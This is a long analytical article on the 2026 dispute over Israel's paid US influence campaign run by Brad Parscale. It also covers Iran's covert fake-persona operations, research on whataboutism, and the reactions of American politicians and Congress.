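Al-Alam, Iran's Arabic-language state channel, covered the subject on 19 July, but drew on the Wall Street Journal's investigation. *كيف تسعى 'إسرائيل' لتحسين صورتها في أميركا من خلال خطة بملايين الدولارات؟* (2026) mostly follows the Journal's facts and keeps the denials by Parscale and Salem Media, but uses Al-Alam's own vocabulary. It puts Israel's name in quotation marks and repeatedly uses a phrase that means roughly "the bastard entity". It also directly quotes Vance as accusing Israeli officials of wanting to prolong "the aggression", Tehran's word for the war, which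 an American vice president is unlikely to have used.

Al-Alam repeated the finding of a March Pew Research Center poll that about 60% of American adults had a negative view of Israel. That figure is awkward for Iran's argument, because if Israel was trying to buy the American public's support for a war, it was not working well. Iran's case has to rest on Israel's influence over a narrower audience, such as Trump's supporters or the people around him.

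### Iranian influence operations aimed at Americans

Iran has also tried to influence Americans in secret, and in some ways it concealed more than Israel did. The operators of the Iranian networks pretended to be Americans, whereas Parscale registered his firm and labelled its websites.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a probably Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), the operators gave ChatGPT instructions in Persian and asked for short comments in English or Spanish, usually about a dozen at a time, which they posted on X under the names of invented residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women whose phones hid their faces. Accounts posing as Latinos wrote about the rights of Latinos in the United States, but also claimed that Iran's military strength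 had forced Washington to negotiate.

The posts drew little attention, typically getting between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed the operation in the lowest of six categories for how far such campaigns spread. Four months earlier, it had banned five accounts that wrote for the same operation and for an older Iranian one. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) notes that one of the X accounts they wrote for had 157 followers and followed 895 people.

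A larger network came to light on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Clemson University researchers Murray and Linvill (2026) identified at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects the country's political system. Some posted in Spanish and claimed to belong to people in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Others posted in English and claimed to belong to Scottish, English and Irish people.

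Euronews (2026) reported that the operators spent months building a following on X, Instagram and Bluesky, and that the Scottish accounts did so by posting landscape photographs and supporting independence. The American accounts, many of them posing as Latina women, discussed immigration. After the first strikes on 28 February they switched to defending Iran, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Darren Linvill told PolitiFact that such campaigns create accounts by hand, establish them in an online community and later use their influence to "push an Iranian agenda".

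The accounts on X wrote 59,403 original posts, which received thousands of reposts and may have reached millions of users, according to The Jerusalem Post. The estimate of millions is less impressive than it sounds because it includes everyone who could have seen a post, and "thousands" of reposts probably means well under one per post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found similar networks on its services. On the same day as the Clemson report, it announced that it had removed Instagram accounts whose operators had posed as a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, among others. The operators used several AI-generated photographs for each character and befriended American users before bringing up politics (The Record, 2026).

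On 27 August Meta announced that it had removed four more Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. Meta gave the news first to Axios, whose report, *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), describes accounts that posed as everyday Americans. The personas included activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a campaign group's summary of Meta's findings, says about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. Some of those followers may have been fake or outside the United States, but the audience was far bigger than STORM-2035 ever had.

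JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* reports that the accounts shared "anti-Republican views", some of them in AI-generated material, along with messages about immigration and the Palestinians. So while Araghchi was appealing to Trump's supporters as fellow victims of Israel, people in Iran were posing as Americans who opposed the Republican Party. The operators and the Foreign Ministry may never have coordinated.

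The propaganda with by far the largest audience is the hardest to attribute to Tehran. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, studied two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X that spread false and AI-generated material about the war. Each had only about 20 accounts at a time, because X kept removing them and new ones kept appearing. Together their posts had more than a billion views and about 16 million likes in the war's first month. Several Iranian embassies shared posts from one of the networks, but ISD found no other sign that a government was behind either. Graphika (2026), a social network analysis company, recorded a similar wave of exaggerated claims about downed American aircraft, which spread with mocking images that were probably AI-generated.

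These cases show that Iran does much of what Araghchi accused Israel of doing, but they do not clear Israel. Friends for Peace also used invented names, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers the August removals, includes a case study of an operation from Israel. In *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats, describes a network of fake accounts that used AI to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. The network's operators timed their posts closely to Israel's air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran.

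Iranian officials do not seem to have answered the findings of Clemson or Meta in any detail. They generally reply that Iran is the one under attack. In August Qalibaf, the speaker of parliament, said the Americans and Israelis had found that they could not defeat Iran militarily and had therefore "entered into a cognitive war and an economic war", NPR's *Top Iran official says U.S. focus on economic warfare* reported. He presumably used "cognitive war" to mean an attempt to change what people think. His claim might explain why Iran would run campaigns of its own, but it is not a denial that Iran runs them.

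### Critics inside Iran

Iran's treatment of its own critics makes Araghchi's concern for silenced critics harder to take seriously. He makes his case to Americans on X, which his government blocked during the protests of 2009, when it was called Twitter. Iranians have since needed software that gets around the filter to use it. The authorities also cut most of the country off from the global internet during protests in November 2019 and again during the war of June 2025.

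More recently, the state reportedly targeted critics online. During the January 2026 uprising, thousands of coordinated accounts on X and Instagram promoted the government's version of events and helped suppress dissent, according to Golden Owl, a group that investigates using publicly available information. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London that is hostile to the Iranian government, reported the finding in *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026). The claim rests on Golden Owl's work alone.

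Araghchi denied the worst accusations from that period, writing in his February post about Adelson that there had been no executions, that no court case had been concluded and that Iran had pardoned more than 2,000 prisoners. But even powerful Iranians can lose their platform. In June, state television cut off Qalibaf's interview about the memorandum.

A week after the July post, Araghchi called the agreement with the United States "the best possible agreement" and said that "lies" had put the Iranian public off it, according to Iran International's *Araghchi says US deal was 'best possible agreement'* (2026). In both countries, he blamed deception for opposition to a deal he had wanted. He may have been right in both cases, but many Iranian hardliners had objected to negotiating at all, and their opposition did not depend on being deceived.

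### Whataboutism

Araghchi's July post is an example of whataboutism, which means answering a charge by pointing to similar conduct by the accuser or the accuser's ally. In a speech the night before, Trump had named Iran among the foreign threats to American elections. Araghchi did not address that charge and asked about Israel instead.

Philosophers call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually treat it as a fallacy when used as a defence. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer. Iran's fake Texans have no bearing on whether Israel paid Parscale, because anyone can look up the payments without trusting Araghchi. Iran's record matters more where he offers only his word, as with the claim that American taxpayers were funding the silencing of critics, and it gives little reason to trust him on that subject.

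Pointing out a double standard can also be useful. Lo conceded in *Hats off to ‘whataboutism’ for exposing Western hypocrisy*, in the South China Morning Post, that the tactic may be self-serving, but argued that it often supplies context people need. *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024), in the Harvard International Law Journal, argues that the objection's relevance depends on whether the accuser owes the accused fair treatment. A court has that duty, so it should not punish one offender while ignoring another. If the United States claims to police foreign influence on everyone's behalf, it is fair to ask why it objects to some countries' campaigns more than to others'.

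The tactic seems to work on Americans. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested it in two survey experiments. They published the experiments in *International Organization* and explained them for general readers in *6+1 Questions* (Chow and Levin 2024). In the first experiment, in August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults read two imaginary news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a government had mistreated refugees. In both stories, the United States condemned the offender and threatened to punish it.

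Chow and Levin varied the offending country (Russia, Turkey or Germany) and its reply. Each participant read that the country had declined to comment, denied everything, or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation cited either a recent, similar American misdeed, a similar one from decades ago, or an unrelated one (the torture of terrorism suspects). Participants then rated the American response and said whether they supported sanctions.

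| American misdeed cited in the reply | Fall in approval of US conduct | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | 18 percentage points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No significant change |

These falls are relative to "no comment". The researchers were surprised that it made little difference whether a friend or an adversary replied. Approval of the American response fell by 21 points when Russia replied and by 22 when Germany did, although the results for Turkey were less consistent. The replies worked mainly by making American criticism seem insincere, which accounted for nearly a third of the lost approval.

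In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a second experiment, with 3,200 people, to test whether the US government could repair the damage by responding. Responses to the story about refugees repaired part of it. Admitting fault and pointing to improvements already made restored 11 points of approval, and describing America's wider record of helping refugees restored eight. No response made a measurable difference for the story about election interference, which is closer to Araghchi's subject.

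The results suggest that Americans might listen to Araghchi's argument even though they dislike his government. But neither experiment included Iran or a country at war with the United States, and the replies in both accused America itself, whereas Araghchi accused an American ally and cast America as the victim. Participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation against the United States, which nobody had done for Araghchi's claim about taxpayers' money.

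## American politicians and commentators who accused Israel

Few Americans seem to have reacted to Araghchi's post, but many had already accused Israel of something similar. The argument over whether Israel had pulled the United States into the war began in its first week. Two days before Araghchi posted, Vice President Vance complained of an Israeli-funded campaign.

### Accusations from March to June 2026

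Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said after a briefing in early March that Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran for 40 years and had finally found "a president stupid enough" to join in. The Washington Times (2026) replied on 5 March that the claim that conniving Jews had tricked Trump into a war was a common antisemitic trope. It quoted Trump as saying he had expected Iran to attack first and "might have forced Israel's hand". However, Van Hollen had blamed Netanyahu rather than Jews, and Trump had an obvious reason to deny that anyone had led him into the war.

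Some of Trump's supporters agreed with Van Hollen. Megyn Kelly, a former Fox News host, said, "This war is clearly Israel's war," according to New Lines Magazine's *Epic Fury in the MAGA-verse Over Iran* (2026). Marjorie Taylor Greene, once a Trump loyalist, posted that she and others had voted for "ZERO wars". Later that month Joe Kent, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned over the war and appeared on Tucker Carlson's podcast the next day. His resignation reopened the Republican dispute over Israeli influence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Joe Kent's resignation over Iran war reignites antisemitism fears* (2026).

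Axios' *Vance's greatest challenge* (2026) reported that by late March, administration officials also suspected foreign agents of secretly spreading the story that Iran wanted to negotiate with Vance. Andrew Surabian, a Vance adviser, called a CNN report about this "a coordinated foreign propaganda op" but named no country. Another official told Axios, "It's an Israeli op against JD." Axios added that there was no evidence of one. Officials were therefore blaming Israel well before they could cite TIME's article.

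Vance openly criticised Israel after the June memorandum, reminding Israeli officials who disliked the deal that American taxpayers were paying for their country's defence, according to The New American's *Vance to Israel*. The same article reports that Hillary Clinton had told The New Yorker that Israel never stopped pressing Washington to attack Iran while she was Barack Obama's secretary of state.

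In another June interview, with the conservative commentator Allie Beth Stuckey, Vance objected to people who treated criticism of the Israeli government as "Jew hatred". Stuckey thought some critics had the opposite problem of blaming Israel for everything, which she called "Israel derangement syndrome". Vance agreed that "both are bad", The Blaze reported, but said defending Trump's decision to end the war had made him "particularly sensitive" to Israeli influence.

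### What Vance told Joe Rogan

In the podcast episode posted on 15 July, Vance described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" to derail the negotiations with Iran. He said some people in the Israeli system were manipulating American opinion to keep the war going "not towards any objective, but just indefinitely", as quoted in Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026). He said paid influencers were attacking him "viciously" for doing what the president had asked. He did not name Parscale and referred only to "a former Trump campaign person".

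Vance, who had been leading the talks, knew some of this firsthand because he was a target. In The Jerusalem Post's *JD Vance says Israeli funded campaign attacked him over Iran deal*, he mentions social media posts, leaks to reporters, and claims that he was under Qatar's influence or took "marching orders from Tucker Carlson". As vice president, he also had access to intelligence. He said the administration had seen "exact evidence" that certain Israeli officials hated the deal, and that he knew "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that some were trying to turn Americans against it.

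Vance did not describe that evidence. Reuters' *Vance says some in Israeli government sought to sway US* (2026) reports that senior Israeli officials were telling reporters anonymously that the deal's terms were bad for Israel, so it is easy to show that they disliked it. But listeners had only Vance's word for the more serious charge of a hidden effort to prolong the war.

His remarks about payments came from a TIME article. According to *The Truth About Foreign Influence Campaigns in America* (2026), a page on Megyn Kelly's website, a friend had sent him the article, which he said had come out "yesterday".

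Vance also made the article sound more certain than it was. He told Rogan that it showed a foreign campaign "being funded to tank the very deal that I was pursuing". TIME had reported that American officials suspected this and that Parscale denied it. Those officials worked in Vance's own administration, so his account does not independently corroborate theirs, and he may have been repeating their suspicions. Raw Story reported that a White House spokesperson had declined to comment to TIME, saying they were unaware of the campaign.

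Vance accused Israel of trying to prolong the war, but he disagreed with Araghchi, who wrote that Israel had tricked Washington into it. When Rogan asked whether he thought the United States would have fought without Israeli influence, Vance answered, "yes, yes I do." He said Trump believed, independently of anything Israel did, that Iran should not have a nuclear weapon. He also denied that Israeli "blackmail" had pushed the United States into the war, according to Edelson (2026) in the Ynetnews article *Vance*.

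Vance told Rogan that Israel has 9 million people and the United States 330 million, so Israel would naturally try to influence Americans, as Qatar and Russia did. He objected to American leaders who let such campaigns affect their judgement, rather than to foreign persuasion itself. That puts much of the blame on Americans, and it explains why The Jerusalem Post could report that he had "downplayed" Israel's influence on policy in an interview that other outlets treated as an attack on Israel.

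He said the money for the campaign came from "certain elements within the Israeli government" and did not say that American taxpayers had paid for it. When he brought up taxpayers in June, he was talking about military aid. He complained of dishonest attacks, but they had not silenced him, since he was speaking on a three-hour podcast.

Vance had political reasons to make the accusation. By mid-July his Iran deal was in trouble, and in a Jewish Chronicle column, *Vance’s rambling about Israeli conspiracies to tank the Iran deal*, Dominic Green (2026) accused him of shifting the blame onto Israel. Vance told Rogan that Israel was losing the argument in America, especially among young Republicans, and called himself a "reasonable moderate" who wanted a normal alliance with it. These motives are a reason to ask for his evidence, but they don't make the accusation false.

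### Massie, Bannon and other Republicans

Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who often criticises both Trump and Israel, came closest to Araghchi's view. He told the Washington Examiner that Israel was paying influencers to go after anyone who threatened "their welfare, their subsidies for their genocide and their war". He thought Vance "might be getting a taste of what I got", referring to pro-Israel groups' online campaign to remove him from Congress.

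Massie and Araghchi both mentioned paid influencers, attacks on critics and American public money, but they connected them differently. Massie said that Israel pays influencers to protect its American aid, while Araghchi wrote that Israel uses American money to silence critics. Massie could be right about Israel's aims even if Araghchi were wrong about the source of the money, just as a farmers' lobby can campaign to keep farm subsidies without spending them on the campaign.

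Massie believed Vance's allegation but questioned his motives. He said he was "genuinely opposed" to funding Israel, while the vice president was only trying to put "some daylight" between himself and a bad policy so he would be "viable in 2028". Vance's office declined to comment.

Steve Bannon, a podcaster and Trump's former chief strategist, objected more narrowly to Parscale's position at Salem Media. He asked how "a registered foreign agent" could be running the country's second-largest conservative talk network, Ynet reported on 19 July, citing the Wall Street Journal.

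Bannon's word "running" is an exaggeration, because Parscale is not Salem's chief executive. Otherwise, his complaint is the best documented of the American accusations, because Parscale's registration and his job at Salem are both public. It does not depend on anonymous officials or influencers' private chats. But FARA does not stop a registered agent from helping to manage a broadcaster.

Kelly returned to the subject on 17 July, the day of Araghchi's post. Her guest was Alex Bruesewitz, a political adviser to Trump who wanted influencers to disclose more about paid political posts. He had complained about such posts so often that some people had called for his dismissal. The two discussed why Israel's influencer campaign was failing and how it was hurting the pro-Israel cause. Araghchi, by contrast, described a campaign that had fooled a government.

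A US intelligence official told TIME that the campaign was unusual because it targeted the president's own base rather than swing voters or the general public, according to Ynetnews. This may have particularly offended Republicans.

### Democrats and the 2026 elections

Democrats talked more about campaign donations and military aid than about Parscale. The Intercept (2026) reported that on 10 June, Representative Ro Khanna of California became the first member of Congress to sign a pledge from the group TrackAIPAC. Signatories promise to counter foreign influence and to refuse money from AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby in Washington, which is itself an American organisation.

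By late July some Democrats had adopted Trump's slogan. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Senate candidate in Michigan, called himself the country's most "America First" candidate and objected to sending money to "some other country's war machine", according to Axios' *Some Democrats tout their version of "America First"* (2026). El-Sayed was referring to aid, as Araghchi was in his Guardian article.

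Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democratic congressional candidate, accused Parscale of facilitating foreign interference in a Democratic primary in Arizona, Raw Story reported on 14 July.

Israel's American contractors remained an issue until the midterm elections on 3 November. The day before, EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* reported that two people whom the news site Drop Site had linked to Mike Rogers's Republican Senate campaign in Michigan had filed foreign-agent forms for an Israeli-backed communications project. On election day, *Ashley Hinson’s Digital Chief Oversees Firm Paid Millions to Push Israeli Propaganda* (Sweet, 2026) reported that Hinson, the Republican candidate for Senate in Iowa, had hired the co-founder of a consulting firm with a $9.9 million Israeli contract. Sharing a consultant with a foreign government may embarrass a candidate,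 but it is not evidence that the government directs the campaign.

### American reactions to the post itself

Common Dreams used Araghchi's post to criticize Trump. Its article began with the president's 16 July speech on Chinese interference, which it called a string of "baseless conspiracy theories". It then said Araghchi had noticed a foreign campaign by one of Trump's longtime allies that Trump was overlooking. It took the details that followed, including Parscale's denial, from TIME. The article did not examine whether American taxpayers had paid for anything or mention Iran's own influence operations.

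No prominent American politician is known to have endorsed the post, dismissed it as enemy propaganda or criticised others for repeating it. This is probably because Americans who shared Araghchi's suspicions could quote TIME or Vice President Vance, and had nothing to gain from quoting a minister whose country was at war with the United States, while Vance was a more important opponent for Israel's supporters to answer.

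Araghchi had drawn more criticism with a similar post in October 2025. Van Jones, a CNN commentator, had said on television that Iranian and Qatari disinformation was fuelling outrage over pictures of dead children in Gaza, then apologised for being insensitive. Araghchi seized on the apology and wrote that Israel, unlike Iran, paid social media users. Iran International reported that his post led people to examine Iran's own conduct online.

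According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Iranian messaging works partly because it plays on divisions that Americans already have, including the one over Israel. The order of events in July fits that account, since Americans made most of the accusations first and Araghchi then repeated them.

The table compares his post with what Vance, Massie and Bannon said about the campaign that month.

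| Claim | Araghchi | Vance | Massie | Bannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel pays to influence Americans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied, by calling Parscale a foreign agent |
| Israel manipulated the US into the war | Yes | No, but some Israelis want to prolong it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The campaign targets critics | Yes, it silences them | Yes, it attacked him | Yes, anyone who threatens Israel's aid | Not mentioned |
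| American taxpayers pay for the campaign | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed; Israel is protecting its aid | Not mentioned |

### Bills in Congress and complaints to the Justice Department

The main response in Congress was the Foreign Propaganda Disclosure Act, which Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, introduced on 24 August with another Republican and two Democrats. According to her office's *Rep. Anna Paulina Luna Introduces Bipartisan Bill Requiring Influencers to Disclose Payments* (2026), the bill would add social media influencers to FARA's definition of a "publicity agent". It would define an influencer as anyone whose account earns money on the platform.

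Someone with a monetised account would be a foreign agent only if they were also acting for a foreign government or other foreign client. The new definition could miss people who take foreign money for posts but have no monetised account, although FARA's existing wording might still apply to them.

In her announcement, Luna blamed "foreign adversaries" and did not mention Israel. But Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group introduces bill to make influencers register under FARA* (2026) reports that the bill followed accusations among conservatives that Qatar, Turkey, Ukraine and Israel were trying to steer online debate. Luna had sometimes called for an end to American aid to Israel, and had faced scrutiny over her contacts with Russian leaders.

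She told Politico that she had seen influencer contracts "in the millions" and knew the names of people who had taken foreign money, according to Raw Story's *MAGAworld in peril as GOP rep zeroes in on 'wild west'* (2026). She would not identify them, so it is unclear how many worked for Israel. A person familiar with her thinking said that if Republican leaders blocked the bill, she might use a discharge petition, which lets a majority of House members force a vote.

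KSL's *Congress pushes to require social media influencers to disclose some payments* (2026) reported that it was unclear in late August when the House might vote on the bill. ICNL's *FARA Related Legislation*, a tracker kept by a legal organisation for nonprofits, lists the bill separately from enacted laws. No congressional hearing on Parscale's campaign is known to have followed TIME's article.

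Two other efforts in Congress concerned foreign influence but were not responses to the campaign. In June, before TIME published, a Senate committee approved a bill to tighten the rules on foreign lobbying. The bill's backers were worried about China, Russia and Iran, according to IANS's *US Senate advances bill to counter foreign influence, hidden lobbying* (2026). On 20 July, Representative Kat Cammack of Florida said there was "absolutely" foreign interference on Capitol Hill. She wanted compulsory background checks for House staff, which would not affect influencers, according to Lauren Green's *Cammack says there is 'absolutely' foreign interference on Capitol Hill* (2026).

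Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the Quincy Institute argued in a complaint to the Justice Department that FARA already covers paid influencers. If they are right, the department can act without a new law. Public Citizen's *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents* concerns 14 to 18 people whom Bridges Partners, another of Israel's contractors, was paying under a plan called the "Esther Project". According to the complaint, FARA applies to anyone who does publicity work at a foreign government's "order, request, or under the direction or control", even through intermediaries. Such a person must register within ten days.

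The same reasoning could apply to influencers in Parscale's network, depending largely on whether sending them suggested wording and paying for the resulting posts amounts to a request. An influencer might argue that it was a "collaboration" instead, which is how Eyal Yakoby described his arrangement.

Prosecutors have brought a case of this kind before, but not against the influencers. They charged two employees of a Russian state broadcaster with violating FARA and conspiring to launder money after discovering that Russian state media had funded a company that produced videos by well-known conservatives, KSL reported.

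In April 2026 a rumour spread that the Justice Department was investigating influencers paid to argue for or against the Iran war. The Bulwark's *MAGA Influencers Are Salivating Over Jailing Each Other* traced it to an anonymous account on X and found no evidence of an investigation. Supporters and opponents of the war both welcomed the rumour, each expecting the other side to go to prison. The Bulwark thought a real investigation unlikely, because Pam Bondi had scaled back FARA enforcement early in her time as Trump's attorney general. The department is not known to have taken any action against Parscale or his firm since.

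## How Israel, Parscale and other governments answered

Parscale can point to his disclosures, which the operators of Iran's fake American accounts cannot do. He registered with the Justice Department, filed his contract and put Israel's name on his websites. The Washington Examiner's critical article *Israel funds front websites* acknowledged that he and Israel had been more transparent than some foreign agents. Qatar and other governments also spend heavily to sway Americans, and many conservatives supported Israel long before anyone offered to pay them. On this view, Israel was openly making its case in an allied country while antisemitism was rising, and Araghchi presented ordinary advocacy as a plot.

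Israel had been less open in the past. In 2009, after a war in Gaza, a Foreign Ministry official told an Israeli newspaper that the ministry was hiring people to promote Israel on social media, including to Americans. The official said they would not have to reveal whom they worked for, according to Michigan Public (2024), an American public radio broadcaster. It also quoted Achiya Schatz, whose organisation had reported on Israeli influence campaigns, as saying that Israelis felt under attack online "around the clock", so "shooting back" seemed reasonable to many of them.

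### Parscale's denials

Parscale is not known to have answered Araghchi, but he answered TIME and Vance. He told TIME he had never "funded, organized or participated in any effort to undermine President Trump", including over the June memorandum. Ynet reported that he blamed anonymous officials for inventing a conflict and making him "the bogeyman". Two days after Vance recorded his interview with Rogan, Parscale told the Washington Examiner there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration.

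Nobody has published proof that he did. But Parscale also said that everything he had created and done was "publicly disclosed through the FARA process", and no one can confirm that from the filings, which don't mention the private group chats that TIME's three sources described. The filings are incomplete if he ran such chats, but he had nothing to disclose about them if he wasn't involved.

In March, Parscale objected to the term "foreign influence campaign". He said his firm was correcting "demonstrably false claims by Iran" and publishing facts in line with American policy. But under his contract, Israel judges the firm partly by "sentiment movement", meaning how much it changes the feelings of the people it reaches. A government that pays for that is running an influence campaign, even if everything it publishes is true.

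His point about American policy was stronger in March, when the United States and Israel were fighting the same war, than after the June memorandum, when material that served Israel's policy could work against Trump's. Netanyahu opposed the deal but kept quiet in public, hoping it would collapse, according to Axios' *Netanyahu confronts Vance over his criticism of Israeli government* (2026).

Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at Public Citizen, did not think disclosure made the work normal. He told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of any lobby, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. Businesses routinely pay specialists to move their pages up the rankings, so the technique is less unusual than Holman suggests. But people who find a shop's website know it wants to sell them something, while those who find Fact Signal or Feeding You Fiction, two of Parscale's fact-checking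 sites, may not realise that a government is paying for the fact-checking.

### Could people see who was paying?

The websites disclosed who was paying at the bottom of their pages, and at least some of the emails did too. In a 22 April email, "The Truth about Iran" asked readers to watch a new advert and share the link with friends. The warning that "if you mess with America, there are consequences" made it sound like an American campaign, but the email also carried a label naming the State of Israel.

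The text messages are harder to defend, because most recipients Responsible Statecraft interviewed did not know who was writing to them. In one conversation, the sender admitted the campaign used "different names" for its organisation.

Followers of the paid influencers had even less information, because Clock Tower X's filings do not list the paid posts. An influencer could have disclosed the payment voluntarily, but if TIME's sources are right about how the network operated, Parscale's defence that everything was public is wrong about these posts.

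### The influencers and Salem Media

Parscale denied that any money from the Israeli contract had gone to influencers, Israel National News reported. But Eyal Yakoby, whom TIME identified as one of the campaign's influencers, said he had accepted money to combat antisemitism online. Both statements could be true if Yakoby's money came from another client or donor. Parscale could clear this up by saying who paid Yakoby.

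Parscale also told TIME that the influencers already supported Israel, and that suggesting he had to pay them to do so was "like suggesting I have to pay the sun to rise". Yakoby similarly said he had never taken money to promote views he did not hold.

This is a good answer to the charge that Israel bought people's opinions, but payment may still lead someone who already agrees with Israel to post more often, at a more useful time, or in the sponsor's words. Companies hire celebrities who already like their products for much the same reason. Whoever paid Yakoby presumably expected to gain something from it.

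When the contract first became public, Truthout, a progressive American news site, asked Salem Media whether Clock Tower X would pay it to carry Israel's messages, and got no reply. Salem did not respond to the Washington Examiner in March either. The Journal's July investigation included Salem's statement that its hosts were not paid to say anything specific about Israel.

Salem had a reason to stay out of any campaign against Trump's deal, because Donald Trump Jr. and Lara Trump had become significant stakeholders in the company, according to Truthout.

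### The filing date and the purpose of the campaign

Clock Tower X registered in September 2025, nine months before the June memorandum, so Israel cannot have hired the firm to attack that deal. The date also makes it less likely that Israel hired Parscale mainly to build support for the 2026 war, although Israel had already fought Iran in June 2025 and may have expected to fight it again.

The date does not show how Israel later used the campaign. Allyvia (2026), one of Parscale's websites, published an article about documents that allegedly described Chinese missile components reaching Iran. The article linked to an earlier post on the anniversary of Iran's 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. That post presented the seizure as a reminder of Iranian hostility to the United States and Israel. The anniversary is 4 November, so the post probably dates from autumn 2025. If so, the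 campaign was warning Americans about Iran within two months of registering, well before the war.

Neither subject has much to do with fighting antisemitism, the campaign's stated purpose. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that he had begun the effort three years earlier, under President Biden, because he "saw a rise in Jewish hatred, not because of any government agenda". A government has been paying for the work since 2025, though his account of his motives may be sincere.

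An Israeli official could argue that defending Israel's wars also combats antisemitism, because hostility to Israel feeds hatred of Jews. By that reasoning, almost any message in Israel's favour would count as work against antisemitism, and Americans would learn very little from the stated purpose about what Israel was paying for.

### Israel's response

Israel said little on the record for two weeks. Netanyahu's office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Vance's accusation. In March, the Israeli Embassy in Washington had ignored the Washington Examiner's questions about the websites.

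Netanyahu and Vance met alone on the evening of 28 July at Blair House, the official guest house near the White House. A senior Israeli official told Axios that Netanyahu raised Vance's criticism of the Israeli government and Israel's standing among Republicans. The official called the conversation "frank and candid", and one American official called it "direct", terms diplomats often use for a tense meeting. Another American official said it was cordial and not confrontational.

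Vance's complaint went beyond paid influencers. According to Axios, he believed Netanyahu was using associates and friendly media in Israel and the United States to undermine him.

The next day, ABC News asked Netanyahu about Vance's claim that people in the Israeli government were funding a campaign against the negotiations. "Well, we're not actually," he replied, according to JNS's *‘Not our policy'* (2026). He said he and Vance had "straightened that out". Members of his government might have personal opinions, he added, but he alone set its policy.

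Netanyahu denied a campaign against diplomacy with Iran, which is narrower than what Araghchi alleged. He could hardly have denied paying for a campaign to improve Israel's image, because the contract is public. His denial is also compatible with Vance's allegation, since Vance blamed "certain elements" of the government and not official policy. An official could have encouraged attacks on the deal without Netanyahu's approval. Vance is not known to have withdrawn the accusation, and his office declined to comment on the meeting.

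In the same interview, Netanyahu came closer to answering the charge that Israel had manipulated Washington. He rejected reports that he was pushing Trump to keep fighting and said Trump made the decisions, according to Israel National News. He was sceptical of talks because the Iranians "always lie, they always cheat", but on whether pressure might change that, he said, "Give it a try." Vance, who said he had been in the room, also said the decision to attack was Trump's own. Both men had reasons to say so, though Vance had just shown he was willing to criticise Israel.

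Netanyahu blamed Israel's falling popularity on the spread of social media and other countries' manipulation of it "with bot farms and other things", as reported in JNS's *Netanyahu discusses Iran war, US-Israel relations in ‘ABC News’ interview* (2026). A bot farm is a large set of automated accounts. Iran does run fake accounts, but Netanyahu offered no evidence that they had changed American opinion, and his own government's expensive campaign suggests that doing so is hard.

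"He was supposed to make things better," an Israeli official familiar with Parscale's contract told TIME anonymously, complaining that Israel had paid Parscale a lot and "things have only gotten worse." The complaint weakens the claim that the campaign was only about antisemitism, because the official was judging it by Israel's popularity. It is also hard to reconcile with Araghchi's description of a campaign powerful enough to fool a government. But opinion might have fallen further without Parscale, and the official had an obvious interest in blaming a contractor for the effects of two unpopular wars.

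### The antisemitism objection

Antisemites have long claimed that Jews secretly control governments, start wars for their own benefit and suppress anyone who objects. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery published in Russia in 1903, helped spread that idea around the world. Araghchi's post accused Israel of tricking an American administration into a war and silencing its critics, and some readers may understandably connect that accusation with the older claims, whatever he intended.

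Israel's defenders had made related objections before Araghchi posted. In March, The Washington Times called the claim that Jews had tricked Trump into the war an antisemitic trope. On 9 July Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, objected to Vance's remark that Israel could not kill its way out of every security problem. Oren (2026), in *The Israeli Response to Vance*, called the remark a "blood libel", a term for the medieval lie that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals. He accepted that Vance might be spreading such ideas inadvertently. But Oren was writing about military force, before TIME's article appeared, so his argument does not apply to the evidence about Parscale.

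The best reply is that Israel is a government that signed a contract. The contract lists the client, the contractor and the price, and a critic can object to it without believing anything about Jews. Americans criticise Qatar's spending on the same grounds. Vance made much the same point in his Rogan interview, reported by Jewish Insider, when he called Israel an ally "like France or like the United Kingdom", with which Washington would sometimes disagree.

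Vance was also somewhat careful about whom he blamed. He said many people in the Israeli government liked the peace process, and he called Israel's ambassador "a really good guy", The Jerusalem Post reported. But later in the interview he said that the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had links to the highest levels of American and Israeli intelligence, and speculated about a left-leaning "Israeli deep state". Those claims are much further from anything in Parscale's filings, and the objection is to such talk of hidden networks.

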